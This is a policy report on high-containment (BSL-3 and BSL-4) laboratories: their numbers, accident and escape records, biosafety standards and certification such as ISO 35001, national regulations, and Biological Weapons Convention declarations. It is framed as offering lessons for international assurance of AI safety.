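# High-containment laboratories, the COVID-19 origins dispute, and what they teach about assuring other states of AI safety

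## High-containment laboratories and why other states worry about them

A high-containment laboratory operates at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two levels meant to keep dangerous pathogens from escaping. Scientists use these laboratories to diagnose infections, study how pathogens behave and develop vaccines and treatments. A failure in one can make people ill in other countries, whose governments have no say in how the laboratory is run. No international body routinely checks whether these laboratories are safe.

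That gap became a subject of public dispute after 2020, when governments and scientists disagreed over whether COVID-19 began with an infection from an animal or an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified the disease. A similar gap exists for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, since an accident at one of them could also do harm abroad.

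Specialists distinguish biosafety, the measures against accidental infection or release, from biosecurity, the measures against theft, misuse or deliberate release. Biorisk management covers both, along with oversight of dual-use research, legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm.

### The four biosafety levels

Each biosafety level (BSL) adds precautions to the one below. At BSL-1, the level at which school and college teaching laboratories generally work, these are little more than regular hand-washing and minimal protective clothing. BSL-2 covers microbes of moderate hazard. Staff have specific training, outsiders may not enter during work, and any procedure likely to create an infectious aerosol (a mist fine enough to inhale) takes place inside a ventilated biosafety cabinet. Canada uses the term "containment levels", and some laboratories are labelled P1 to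 P4, according to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*.

BSL-3 laboratories handle agents that can cause serious or lethal disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) set out the requirements for these laboratories in the first edition of its biosafety manual in 1983. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as separation from other work, a double-door entry with an airlock, negative air pressure and filtered air. BSL-4, the highest level, is for exotic agents that can infect staff through the air and frequently kill, according to *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues, 2021). These agents include the viruses that cause Ebola, Lassa fever and smallpox, and usually no treatment or vaccine exists for agents at this level.

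A BSL-4 laboratory has several barriers between the pathogen and the outside. The barrier nearest the sample takes one of two forms. In a suit laboratory, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, which keeps the suit at a higher pressure than the room so that air flows out if the suit tears. In a cabinet laboratory, staff stand outside a line of sealed, interconnected cabinets and handle the pathogen through built-in gloves. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023), a survey of the world's BSL-4 laboratories, identified the type of 49 laboratories, of which 41 use suits, seven use cabinets and one uses both.

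The building forms the outer barrier. Fans keep the rooms at negative pressure, below that of the surrounding corridors, so air flows inward through any gap or open door. The extracted air passes through HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filters, which trap microbes. An autoclave sterilises solid waste with pressurised steam before it leaves, and a treatment system heats or chemically disinfects liquid waste before it reaches the drains. All of this depends on upkeep, because filters need testing, seals wear out, and drains can leak.

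A separate scale sorts microbes into four risk groups, from group 1, which does not make healthy adults ill, to group 4, which is likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment is not usually available. Each country assigns microbes to groups itself, so the same microbe can be in different groups in different countries. The risk group does not determine the biosafety level. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that the level should follow from an assessment of the particular procedure. For example, the virus that causes COVID-19 belongs to risk group 3, but the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accept BSL-2 for routine diagnostic samples and ask for BSL-3 when staff grow the virus.

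Some BSL-3 laboratories call themselves "BSL-3+" or "BSL-3 enhanced" because they take extra precautions for riskier experiments that their operators believe do not need BSL-4. No international guidance specifies which precautions justify the label. One laboratory might add an exit shower and a system to disinfect its waste water, while another adds staff training and a stricter emergency plan, and both can use the label. King's College London found 57 laboratories that describe themselves this way, and little or no research showing that the additions make the work safe enough. The plus sign is also used for BSL-2. Yeh and colleagues report that during the pandemic MRIGlobal, a non-profit research organisation in Kansas City, turned a BSL-2 room into a "BSL-2+" room by requiring respirators and marking out an area for changing protective clothing.

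The lack of an agreed definition for BSL-3+ laboratories matters because some of the work most relevant to a pandemic takes place in them, outside BSL-4. The pathogen they study most often is highly pathogenic avian influenza. Researchers have also used them to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and to run "gain of function" experiments, which here means making a potential pandemic pathogen more virulent or more transmissible.

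### How many there are

At the beginning of 2023, King's College London counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories: 51 in operation, three under construction and 15 planned. They were spread across 27 countries, some of which had only planned or unfinished ones. Garbuglia and colleagues cite this count alongside two others. Muluneh and colleagues identified 110 BSL-4 facilities in 34 countries, and the WHO reported 43.

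Part of the disagreement comes from counting unfinished laboratories along with finished ones. In US figures from 2007 and 2008, the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 BSL-4 laboratories, another group of researchers listed 11, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, listed five. The list of 12 included three under construction and two of unconfirmed status, and the list of 11 included four under construction. Excluding these leaves seven on each list, still two more than the GAO counted, even though US rules require laboratories to report their work with the most dangerous pathogens.

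Counts also depend on whether they cover institutions or the self-contained suites within them. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* described eight approved facilities in the European Union in 2013, which together held at least 20 separate subunits. This difference may explain much of the gap between the totals of 69 and 110. Muluneh and colleagues place 46% of their facilities, or about 51, in the WHO's European Region, while King's College London counts 26 in Europe. The WHO's region is larger because it includes Central Asia, but the additional countries have few BSL-4 laboratories.

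Physical requirements for "maximum containment" differ from country to country, which adds to the confusion. King's College London used the criteria in the WHO manual. It started from earlier lists, searched institutional websites and the scientific literature, wrote to the laboratories to confirm its findings, and asked an international group of experts to review the result. Other methods find different laboratories. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified laboratories from their scientific papers and so missed reference and diagnostic laboratories that seldom publish. It found 57 BSL-3 locations worldwide, according to *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, a modelling study that used its results. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries.

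There is no comprehensive international registry to check these totals against. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The urgent need for an overhaul of global biorisk management* calls for an international institution to register and track maximum-containment laboratories.

The number of BSL-4 laboratories appears to be rising, although the total is less certain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a figure of 38 for 2010 and 2011. Construction picked up after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and the 2003 SARS outbreak, and again after COVID-19. Between the start of the pandemic and early 2023, nine countries announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories, including five countries that would be getting their first. Most BSL-4 laboratories are in towns. Of the 62 whose location King's College London could establish, 46 have, or will have,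 more than 50,000 people living within 2.5 miles.

### The accident record

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, compiled the figures that later writers most often repeat. They searched the medical literature and three specialist sources, including the American Biological Safety Association's accident database, for reports in English, Chinese or German. Two authors searched separately and a third checked the data. Of the 164 reports they found, the 94 that met their criteria describe infections with 51 pathogens in 309 people, all caught in laboratories. Eight of those people died.

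The review reports 309 infected people and lists 16 escapes from laboratories separately. Garbuglia and colleagues, among others, misread the 309 as "incidents" that include the escapes.

Procedural error caused 69.3% of the infections, needlestick injuries 7.4% and spills 7.1%. Nobody could establish the source of another 9.1%. Procedural error includes suspected as well as proven breaches, and ranges from poor training and the wrong protective equipment to sniffing a culture dish. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which causes food poisoning, accounts for 154 of the 309 infections, and the reviewers attributed 150 of those to procedural error. A single US outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones produced 109 cases. Without this bacterium, the share due to procedural error drops from 69% to about 41%. Procedural error is still the largest known cause, but the 69%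 figure reflects student teaching more than work in laboratories that handle Ebola.

Only three of the 309 infections involved a pathogen in risk group 4, and 39 involved one in risk group 3. By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved a pathogen in risk group 3. In 12 of the 16, the pathogen got beyond the building's own containment. Eleven escapes happened in research or university laboratories and four in vaccine plants.

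Higher containment seems to help after an incident has occurred. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analysed 1,126 reported incidents, of which 81 involved a death and 148 an outbreak of five or more cases. Higher-containment facilities had better outcomes in their regression models. But the data include only reported incidents, so they cannot show how often laboratories at each containment level have incidents.

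The main weakness of this record is underreporting. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023), which covers the same years, notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents and that published reports significantly understate the problem. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) found no complete earlier list, partly because case studies depend on self-reporting. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their own total may be only a small fraction of the actual number.

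Canadian data help gauge how many infections might be hidden. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in six years that led to an infection, while the worldwide review includes three Canadian infections from 2000 to 2021. A wider search, reported in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice the worldwide review's total for a period about three years longer.

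These gaps make comparisons between countries unreliable. The 2023 review lists 238 infections in the United States and 11 in China. This does not show that US laboratories are 20 times as dangerous, because a country that investigates and publishes its accidents will look worse on such a list than one that does neither.

Two releases show what can happen when containment fails at a site that nobody regards as sinister. The first caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a disease of livestock, on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, England, in August 2007. Contaminated waste water had escaped from old, damaged drainage pipes at a high-containment site there. The virus was a strain isolated in 1967 that no longer circulated in nature but that manufacturers still used to make vaccine, which pointed to a laboratory source. The failure was one of engineering, which better training for laboratory staff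 would not have fixed.

In 2019, a plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou that made vaccine against *Brucella*, a bacterium that normally infects livestock, used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria drifted over the neighbourhood as an aerosol. By the end of November 2020, the city's health commission had reported 10,528 infected people. That is 34 times the 309 in the worldwide review, which does not include the Lanzhou cases. Published accounts disagree about the site. Blacksell and colleagues place the release at a vaccine plant, while Garbuglia and colleagues place it at the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute.

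Brucellosis rarely passes from one person to another, so the harm stayed local, but an escaped respiratory virus could spread to other countries. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) includes the 1977 H1N1 influenza among the outbreaks that researchers have linked, at least tentatively, to a laboratory. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Other governments therefore have a stake in how well foreign laboratories carry out routine tasks such as maintaining drains and checking that disinfectant has not expired.

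### Competence and intentions

A government may fear that a foreign laboratory is making weapons, and may also fear that a laboratory with entirely peaceful aims will have an accident. Evidence that settles one fear does little to settle the other.

Competence assurance is evidence that lets outsiders judge whether an operator can run a dangerous activity safely. For a laboratory, it would include tests of the filters and air pressure, training and maintenance records, an honest log of accidents and near misses, and the findings of inspectors who do not answer to the laboratory's management. Assurance about intentions helps outsiders judge whether the operator means well. It covers who owns and pays for the laboratory, what it studies and why, and whether its stocks and equipment fit the work it claims to do. King's College London found, for instance, that 41 of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories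 with known ownership are government public-health laboratories and 13 are primarily defence laboratories. This is useful to someone worried about weapons, but it does not show whether either kind of laboratory maintains its seals.

A state has to show separately that a laboratory is safe and that it is not developing weapons. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States and its allies were pursuing biological weapons in Ukrainian public-health laboratories, a claim that King's College London calls unfounded. Perfect filter certificates could not have refuted it, since a weapons laboratory can also have excellent filters. Equally, an inspector looking for weapons could have left Pirbright satisfied while its pipes still leaked, or Lanzhou while its disinfectant was still out of date. Secrecy undermines both kinds of assurance, because a state that hides an accident out of embarrassment looks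 to outsiders much like one that is hiding a weapons programme.

A laboratory's competence is hard to infer from general facts about its country. Good laws do not prove good practice, and King's College London warns against treating its scores for national rules as a measure of compliance. Laboratories can also differ within a country. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories*, which covered 18 European countries in 2016 and 2017, found that BSL-3 laboratories for bacteria varied considerably within countries, perhaps as much as between them. The BSL-4 laboratories seemed more alike, but there were too few for a firm conclusion.

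### What a small escape rate adds up to

A worked example shows why an outsider cannot wait and see which laboratories are safe. Suppose that each of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories has the same chance *p* of an escape in any year, and that escapes at different laboratories are independent. Ten years of operation give 51 × 10 = 510 laboratory-years. The chance of no escape in that time is (1 − *p*)^510, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^510. The rates below are illustrative assumptions.

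| Assumed chance of escape per laboratory per year | One laboratory, ten years | At least one escape among 51, ten years | Average interval between escapes among 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% | 196 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 40% | 20 years |
| 1% | 10% | 99% | 2 years |

A neighbouring state might tolerate a 5% chance of an escape somewhere in the world over a decade, but few would be comfortable with 40%. The laboratories in the first two rows would look almost the same from outside. A single laboratory has a 99.9% chance of going ten years without an escape at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher one, so its record is almost no help in telling the two rates apart. Even a decade without an escape at any of the 51 laboratories would be weak evidence for the lower rate, because the chance of that is 95% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one, a ratio of only 1.6.

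Published data narrow the range a little. Blacksell and colleagues list 16 escapes from 2000 to 2021, and Garbuglia and colleagues place one of them, in Taiwan in 2003, in a BSL-4 laboratory. There were about 38 such laboratories in the middle of that period, so one escape in just under 22 years is a rate of roughly 0.12% per laboratory per year. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.7%. The two lower rates in the table fall well inside that interval, but the 1% rate looks too high unless laboratories have kept many escapes quiet.

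US figures for a wider class of laboratories give a second rough check. Between 2004 and 2010 the CDC received 639 reports of releases involving the pathogens and toxins on the federal control list. Eleven described an infected worker, and none of these infections was fatal or is known to have spread. Dividing the eleven infections among the country's 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008 gives a rate of about 0.1% per laboratory per year. But this rate counts infected workers, not escapes into the community, and not every BSL-3 laboratory holds a listed pathogen. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts consider the risk of escape low, especially where regulation is well developed and strongly enforced. To judge the risk, a foreign government therefore needs to know whether enforcement is strong.

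Researchers who need a number for each country have had to use indirect measures. The model in *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* takes the total floor area of a country's BSL-3+ and BSL-4 laboratories and multiplies it by a factor based on the country's Global BioLabs score. Where a laboratory's floor area is missing, the model uses an average. The result can rank countries for planning purposes, but floor area and national legislation reveal little about the physical condition of a particular laboratory, such as the state of its drains.

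The example also assumes that all 51 laboratories are equally safe, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that 46 of them each have a 0.01% chance of an escape per year, and five badly managed ones each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one escape in ten years is about 42%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the five. A neighbouring state could not identify those five from an average for the whole group. It would need evidence about individual laboratories, which an assessor might gather by checking each one against a common standard such as ISO 35001, the international standard for biorisk management.

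## Standards and certification

International standards for BSL-4 laboratories exist, though people often claim otherwise. The WHO has published a biosafety manual since 1983, and in 2019 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published a standard for managing biorisk. No international rule requires laboratories to follow either one, and those that claim to do so seldom have to prove it to anyone abroad.

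No standard binds BSL-4 laboratories worldwide. Binding rules come from national governments and, in Europe, from the European Union, whose Directive 2000/54/EC governs the protection of workers from biological agents.

### Standards, certification and accreditation

A standard is a written set of requirements. If a laboratory reports that it follows one, a foreign government learns what the laboratory is supposed to do but has only the laboratory's word that it does it.

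Certification is a finding by an assessor that a facility or management system meets a standard. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) defines it as attestation by a third party, which rules out the laboratory's own staff. In practice people use the word more loosely. Garbuglia and colleagues describe the certification of laboratory buildings, in which assessors check things such as air pressure, filters, alarms and maintenance records. At BSL-4 they may also check emergency power, the treatment of liquid waste, and whether containment holds when part of the ventilation fails. Depending on the country, the assessor may be a national authority, an independent inspection body or the institution's own biosafety committee. No international scheme makes these certificates comparable, so an outsider needs to know who signed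 a certificate and what they tested.

Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial for defined tasks. Both laboratories and the certifiers that check other organisations can be accredited. A laboratory's accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, is evidence that its test results are reliable, but not that its seals are tight. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, and China has the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment. Outsiders can conclude little from the fact that a laboratory is accredited, including the Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory, until they know what the accreditation covers.

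### The WHO manual

The 1983 edition of the WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* set separate requirements for each biosafety level. Besides airlocks and filters, BSL-3 laboratories had to use protective cabinets, sterilise waste before it left the site and train everyone who worked there, according to Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Global Safety and Health*. In 1984 the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published a US counterpart, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. An inspector could check many of the requirements in either book by walking through a laboratory.

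The WHO revised the manual in 1993 and 2004, and the 2004 edition put more weight on risk assessment. The fourth edition, in 2020, made risk assessment the basis of its approach. Laboratories now choose precautions according to the hazard, the procedure and local conditions, and rely less on a fixed biosafety level. This edition also added recommendations on biosecurity and a section on gain-of-function research.

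The faults of rules tied to lists of pathogens are good reasons for the change. Hadshar's *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), a short study based on reading and anonymous interviews with specialists, reports that the lists miss new threats, encourage box-ticking, and treat work as equally risky wherever and however people do it.

But the change makes it harder for an outsider to check a laboratory. Two laboratories can follow the 2020 manual and still have different equipment because they assessed their risks differently. An inspector has to judge whether each risk assessment was sound, which takes more skill than checking that a laboratory has an airlock. One specialist told Hadshar that US inspectors rely on checklists even where the underlying rules are based on risk, because they are not equipped for the more consultative approach that Britain and Canada use.

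### ISO 35001

ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), applies to any organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological material, except laboratories that test food or animal feed. It grew out of CWA 15793, which an international group wrote in 2008 under the European Committee for Standardization. According to CDC slides (2024), ISO adapted the standard from the 2011 version of CWA 15793.

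The standard governs a management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and checks through which an organisation controls its risks. The system runs in a repeating cycle known as "plan, do, check, act". Managers set objectives and decide how to meet them, staff carry out the plan, the organisation measures the results, and managers correct whatever went wrong.

An auditor would look for evidence under each of the standard's seven main clauses:

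- **Context:** a clear statement of which activities and sites the system covers.
- **Leadership:** a biorisk policy, a biorisk committee and adviser, and defined duties for senior managers.
- **Planning:** an analysis of hazards and threats, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks.
- **Support:** training, a health programme for workers, checks on staff reliability, and control of suppliers.
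- **Operation:** maintenance and calibration, an inventory of biological materials, waste treatment, physical security and emergency exercises.
- **Performance evaluation:** monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by management.
- **Improvement:** investigation of incidents, and corrective action afterwards.

The Lanzhou and Pirbright releases show what such an audit might catch or miss. At Lanzhou, an auditor checking decontamination could have compared the disinfectant in use with the plant's own procedure and noticed that it had expired. The problem at Pirbright would have been harder to catch because ISO 35001 has a clause on maintenance but no specification for drainage pipes. An auditor could only have asked whether the site had identified its drains as a risk and planned to inspect them, and might have missed the drains if the managers had.

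ISO 35001 does not specify wall thickness, room airflow or filter performance. It also has no "normative references", meaning outside documents whose contents count as part of a standard. A laboratory can therefore conform to ISO 35001 without meeting the building requirements in the WHO manual. Garbuglia and colleagues found no universally agreed criteria for building high-containment laboratories, and no certification system with the authority to verify that a building is structurally sound.

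ISO partly addressed this in January 2026 with 139 pages of implementation guidance. It has annexes on design and construction and on extra precautions for high-risk work. The annexes are for information only, and the guidance adds no requirements to those in ISO 35001.

The standard can be expensive to adopt even though it leaves out hardware. In *Worth the risk?*, an article on ISO 35001 in New Zealand, Morris (2024) reports that Blacksell and colleagues list infrastructure costs among the obstacles to certification. This is probably because an honest risk assessment can show that a building needs expensive work, even if the standard does not cover the failing part.

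### How many laboratories hold a certificate

None of the BSL-4 laboratories mapped by King's College London had signed up to ISO 35001, according to *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), a commentary from the US research institution RAND. The commentary gives no date or method for this finding. It is also unclear whether "signed up" means certified, since a laboratory can base its management system on ISO 35001 without applying for a certificate.

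Garbuglia and colleagues, writing 15 months later, broadly support the claim but do not confirm it. They report that several European countries have not widely implemented the standard, that some have no accredited body to carry out the audits, and that national authorities generally do not require a certificate before authorising a laboratory. They do not give the number of certified laboratories.

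Morris, who comes closest to a worldwide answer, reports that "few" biocontainment laboratories had sought certification by mid-2024, and none in New Zealand. She adds that only Indonesia had put ISO 35001 on its list of certifiable standards, and that some Australian laboratories had adopted parts of the standard without certification. Her source for all of this is a personal communication from one specialist, not a survey. *Piloting the ISO 35001:2019 Standard* (Chester and Marsico, 2023) describes a joint project by the CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories to introduce the standard in the United States, beginning with two public health laboratories.

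Certification is therefore rare, and RAND may well be right that no BSL-4 laboratory has it. But its rarity does not show that laboratories rejected the standard. Morris points out that authorities in New Zealand would not recognise a laboratory's certificate. Where a country has no accredited auditor and its regulator does not ask for a certificate, a laboratory has little reason to pay for one.

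### The same virus under different rules

Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, which people catch mainly from ticks and infected livestock, shows how far national rules differ. The WHO and the CDC both place the virus in risk group 4. Garbuglia and colleagues compared the levels at which countries allow or recommend diagnostic work on it:

| Containment level for diagnostic work | Countries |
|---|---|
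| BSL-4 | France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| BSL-3 | Georgia, Kazakhstan, Slovenia, South Africa, United States |
| BSL-2 | Bulgaria, Serbia, Turkey |

Some of this variation may be less alarming than it looks, because for most tests, though not for growing the virus, staff can inactivate a sample first and then handle it safely at a lower containment level. Even so, a German official who learned that a Serbian laboratory had fully followed its national guidance would not know whether it met German expectations.

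Laboratories have also handled the SARS virus at different levels. When the virus escaped from laboratories after the 2003 outbreak, the one in Taiwan was at BSL-4 and those in Singapore and Beijing were at BSL-3. These cases show which levels the laboratories used, but national rules may have allowed others. The guidelines that King's College London compared differ over what to add to BSL-3 for highly pathogenic avian influenza.

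Countries also differ in how often laboratories must renew their licences. Canada and the Philippines require a new licence every year, and Australia every three years. England, Germany, Luxembourg and Kyrgyzstan grant permanent licences. A permanent licence may be decades old, and unless inspectors have visited since, it is weak evidence about the laboratory's present condition.

ISO 35001 cannot remove these differences, because it leaves the containment level to the laboratory's risk assessment and to national law. In principle, a Turkish laboratory at BSL-2 and a French one at BSL-4 could earn the same certificate for diagnostic work on the same virus.

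### Chinese and US rules

China regulates its laboratories through national law. In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations for pathogen laboratories. The regulations set criteria for supervision, procedures for handling pathogens, and legal liability for violations. The government updated them between 2016 and 2018, adding detail on staff safety, and a national biosecurity law followed in 2020.

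The United States has no single law or agency for biosafety. The select agent regulations are mandatory, but they cover only a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The CDC and NIH biosafety handbook is advisory. NIH's guidelines on genetically modified material bind an institution only as a condition of NIH funding. A privately funded laboratory working with an unlisted pathogen can therefore fall outside both the select agent regulations and the NIH guidelines.

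China's rules leave fewer gaps on paper, but a foreign government would still have to find out whether officials enforce them. Hadshar also sees a conflict of interest in the US system, where the same body can fund research and assess its safety.

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed a broader policy that would replace the existing guidelines, which are almost 50 years old. The proposal, *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026), is open for comment until 19 October. The table draws on NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (NIH, 2026).

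| | Current NIH guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Also unmodified microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions |
| What the institution submits | Registration of its biosafety committee, updated every year | A written assurance that it will comply, which NIH must approve every four years |
| Public access to incident reports | On request, under freedom of information law | Every report goes on the institution's public website |
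| Lowering the containment level of a project | NIH approves every case | NIH approves first requests for risk groups 3 and 4, and the institution's committee decides the rest |

The draft is stricter than the current guidelines in some respects and looser in others. Institutions would have to report to NIH any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including a potential exposure. But a few committee members could approve some lower-risk research on behalf of the whole committee, which the current guidelines forbid. An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research on biohazards, whoever pays for it.

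Publishing incident reports would be the most useful change for other governments. Under the current guidelines, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* tells laboratories to report potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4 immediately, but outsiders have to request the reports. Under the draft, a foreign health ministry could read them online and see what kinds of mistakes a laboratory makes and how it responds. The ministry would still depend on the laboratory to report honestly, and a candid laboratory might look worse than a secretive one.

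An outsider would learn less from the four-year assurance, because it is the institution's own promise, supported by information about its policies and procedures. NIH mentions no requirement for a certificate from an outside assessor in its comparison of the rules. The policy would also cover only research with a known or potential risk to human health, so it would probably not cover work on a livestock disease such as foot-and-mouth.

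NIH is seeking views on how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, and on whether risk groups are still a useful starting point for assessing risk. Before the draft appeared, ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, had urged NIH to avoid conflicts with existing rules and to align its policy with international practice where possible.

A separate US policy, issued on 28 July 2026, prohibits federally funded research that meets its definitions of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and "international research of concern". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. The WHO manual moved in a similar direction in 2020. A ban on certain experiments does not help an outsider judge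 how competently a laboratory does the work that is still allowed.

### For and against a process standard

King's College London recommends that all laboratories doing high-consequence work with pathogens adopt ISO 35001. The standard covers how an organisation manages risk and does not prescribe equipment, so a laboratory can use it under any country's laws. Countries with few biosafety laws can use it as a model. It is also ready to use, whereas a treaty could take years to negotiate.

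An international standard may also be easier for some governments to accept. Two specialists told Hadshar that some countries would never adopt US standards, on principle. The lead author of ISO 35001 was the head of a US CDC division, according to CDC's *ISO 35001 Standard Published*. But the standard came from a committee on which any interested national standards body can be represented, so a government can adopt it without deferring to the United States.

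Another advantage is that a laboratory following the standard accumulates risk assessments, training files, maintenance logs and incident reports. An auditor can compare these records with one another and with what staff do. After a suspected accident, investigators could also examine them instead of relying only on people's memories.

Critics can reply that a laboratory may keep good records and still have poor practice. It can write an excellent procedure for changing disinfectant and then fail to follow it. Internal audits are supposed to catch this, but laboratories may neglect them. Morris describes a study by Bowolaksono and colleagues, who used a checklist of 202 items from ISO 35001 to assess 11 university laboratories in Indonesia. Performance evaluation was consistently the weakest area, mainly because most of the laboratories had not done internal audits. BSL-4 laboratories may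 do better, but the study shows that an organisation can set up much of a management system without the audits that would reveal its failures.

There is also little evidence that biosafety standards prevent accidents. One of Hadshar's specialists said the field had almost no evidence to work with, because nobody collects basic results such as the number of incidents per laboratory per year. Morris cites research on OHSAS 18001, a general workplace safety standard, as evidence that management systems improve safety. This gives some support to ISO 35001, but ordinary workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure whether they fall. Escapes from BSL-4 laboratories are so rare that comparing certified and uncertified laboratories for decades might not produce a clear result.

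A certificate's value to an outsider depends heavily on how often badly run laboratories obtain one. Suppose again that five of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories (about 10%) are badly run, and that 90% of the well-run laboratories (about 41) pass an audit. The other pass rates below are also hypothetical.

| Share of badly run laboratories that pass | Badly run laboratories with a certificate | Badly run share of all certified laboratories |
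|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1% |

The certificate is worthless in the first row, where good and bad laboratories pass equally often, but strong evidence in the last. An audit of paperwork alone would probably be closer to the first row, since a badly run laboratory can still produce tidy documents. Unannounced visits, interviews with technicians and equipment tests would make it harder for such a laboratory to pass. Few or no BSL-4 laboratories are certified at present, so the lack of a certificate does not help an outsider tell a good laboratory from a bad one.

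The auditor's independence also matters. King's College London warns that certification by national regulators would have limited credibility abroad, especially when the certifying country has no record of transparency. Several proposals would have an international body certify laboratories instead. Without such a body, foreign governments depend largely on what each state chooses to declare about its own laboratories.

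## Declarations and country scores

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, many governments report to one another every year on their high-containment laboratories. The 1972 treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 190 member states, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. It has no inspectors, and talks on a protocol to verify compliance collapsed in 2001. The yearly reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), are the treaty's only formal tool for openness.

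Researchers outside government have also scored countries on how well they regulate laboratories, mostly by reading those countries' laws. Both the reports and the scores are based on what a state has written about itself.

### What the yearly reports cover

Members agreed on the reports in 1986 "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The treaty's small secretariat gives their history in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. Members expanded the forms in 1991 and made minor changes in 2011, when they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists. Six forms remain:

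- **Form A:** laboratories with the highest containment, and research programmes on defence against biological weapons.
- **Form B:** outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern.
- **Form C:** policies on publishing research.
- **Form E:** laws, regulations and other measures.
- **Form F:** past offensive or defensive weapons programmes.
- **Form G:** vaccine plants.

On Form A, a state names all its BSL-4 laboratories, gives their locations and describes their work in general terms. A state with no BSL-4 laboratory reports its BSL-3 laboratories instead. No form requires a state to list its BSL-3+ laboratories, where researchers do much of the work on avian influenza. On Form E, a state describes its rules on biosafety and laboratory biosecurity.

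These forms come from a weapons treaty and mostly help a reader judge intentions. A foreign official can learn from Form A that a laboratory exists and what it studies, but not whether it passed its last filter test. In *Biosafety and Risky Research*, his testimony to the US Congress, Koblentz (2023) proposed adding questions about competence: whether each laboratory follows ISO 35001, what biorisk policies it has, and how the state enforces its laws. Koblentz co-directs the Global BioLabs project, which produced the King's College London survey.

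The Lanzhou release shows what the forms can miss. The plant made an animal vaccine, and Russia has proposed adding animal vaccine plants to Form G, which suggests that the present form does not cover them. China could have reported the outbreak itself on Form B, but by then thousands of people had caught the disease.

### Who files, and who reads the reports

Seventeen states filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987. The number was only 35 in 2003, or 23% of members, and first exceeded half of members in 2021, according to *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a briefing by the head of the convention's secretariat (Feakes, 2023). King's College London found that between 78 and 92 states filed each year from 2017 to 2021, and that 35–40% of them made their reports public.

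Participation has risen since. A record 113 states filed in 2024, about 60% of members. By mid-August 2025, 102 had filed for that year's round, 35% of them publicly, according to *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), a machine-generated transcript of talks in Geneva. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Feakes credits this largely to training that a few governments pay for voluntarily, and warns that the gains could reverse if the money stops.

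Of the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory in early 2023, King's College London recorded only two as filing no reports. Most of the newer filers therefore probably have no such laboratory, so the rise in filing adds less information about BSL-4 laboratories than it might seem to.

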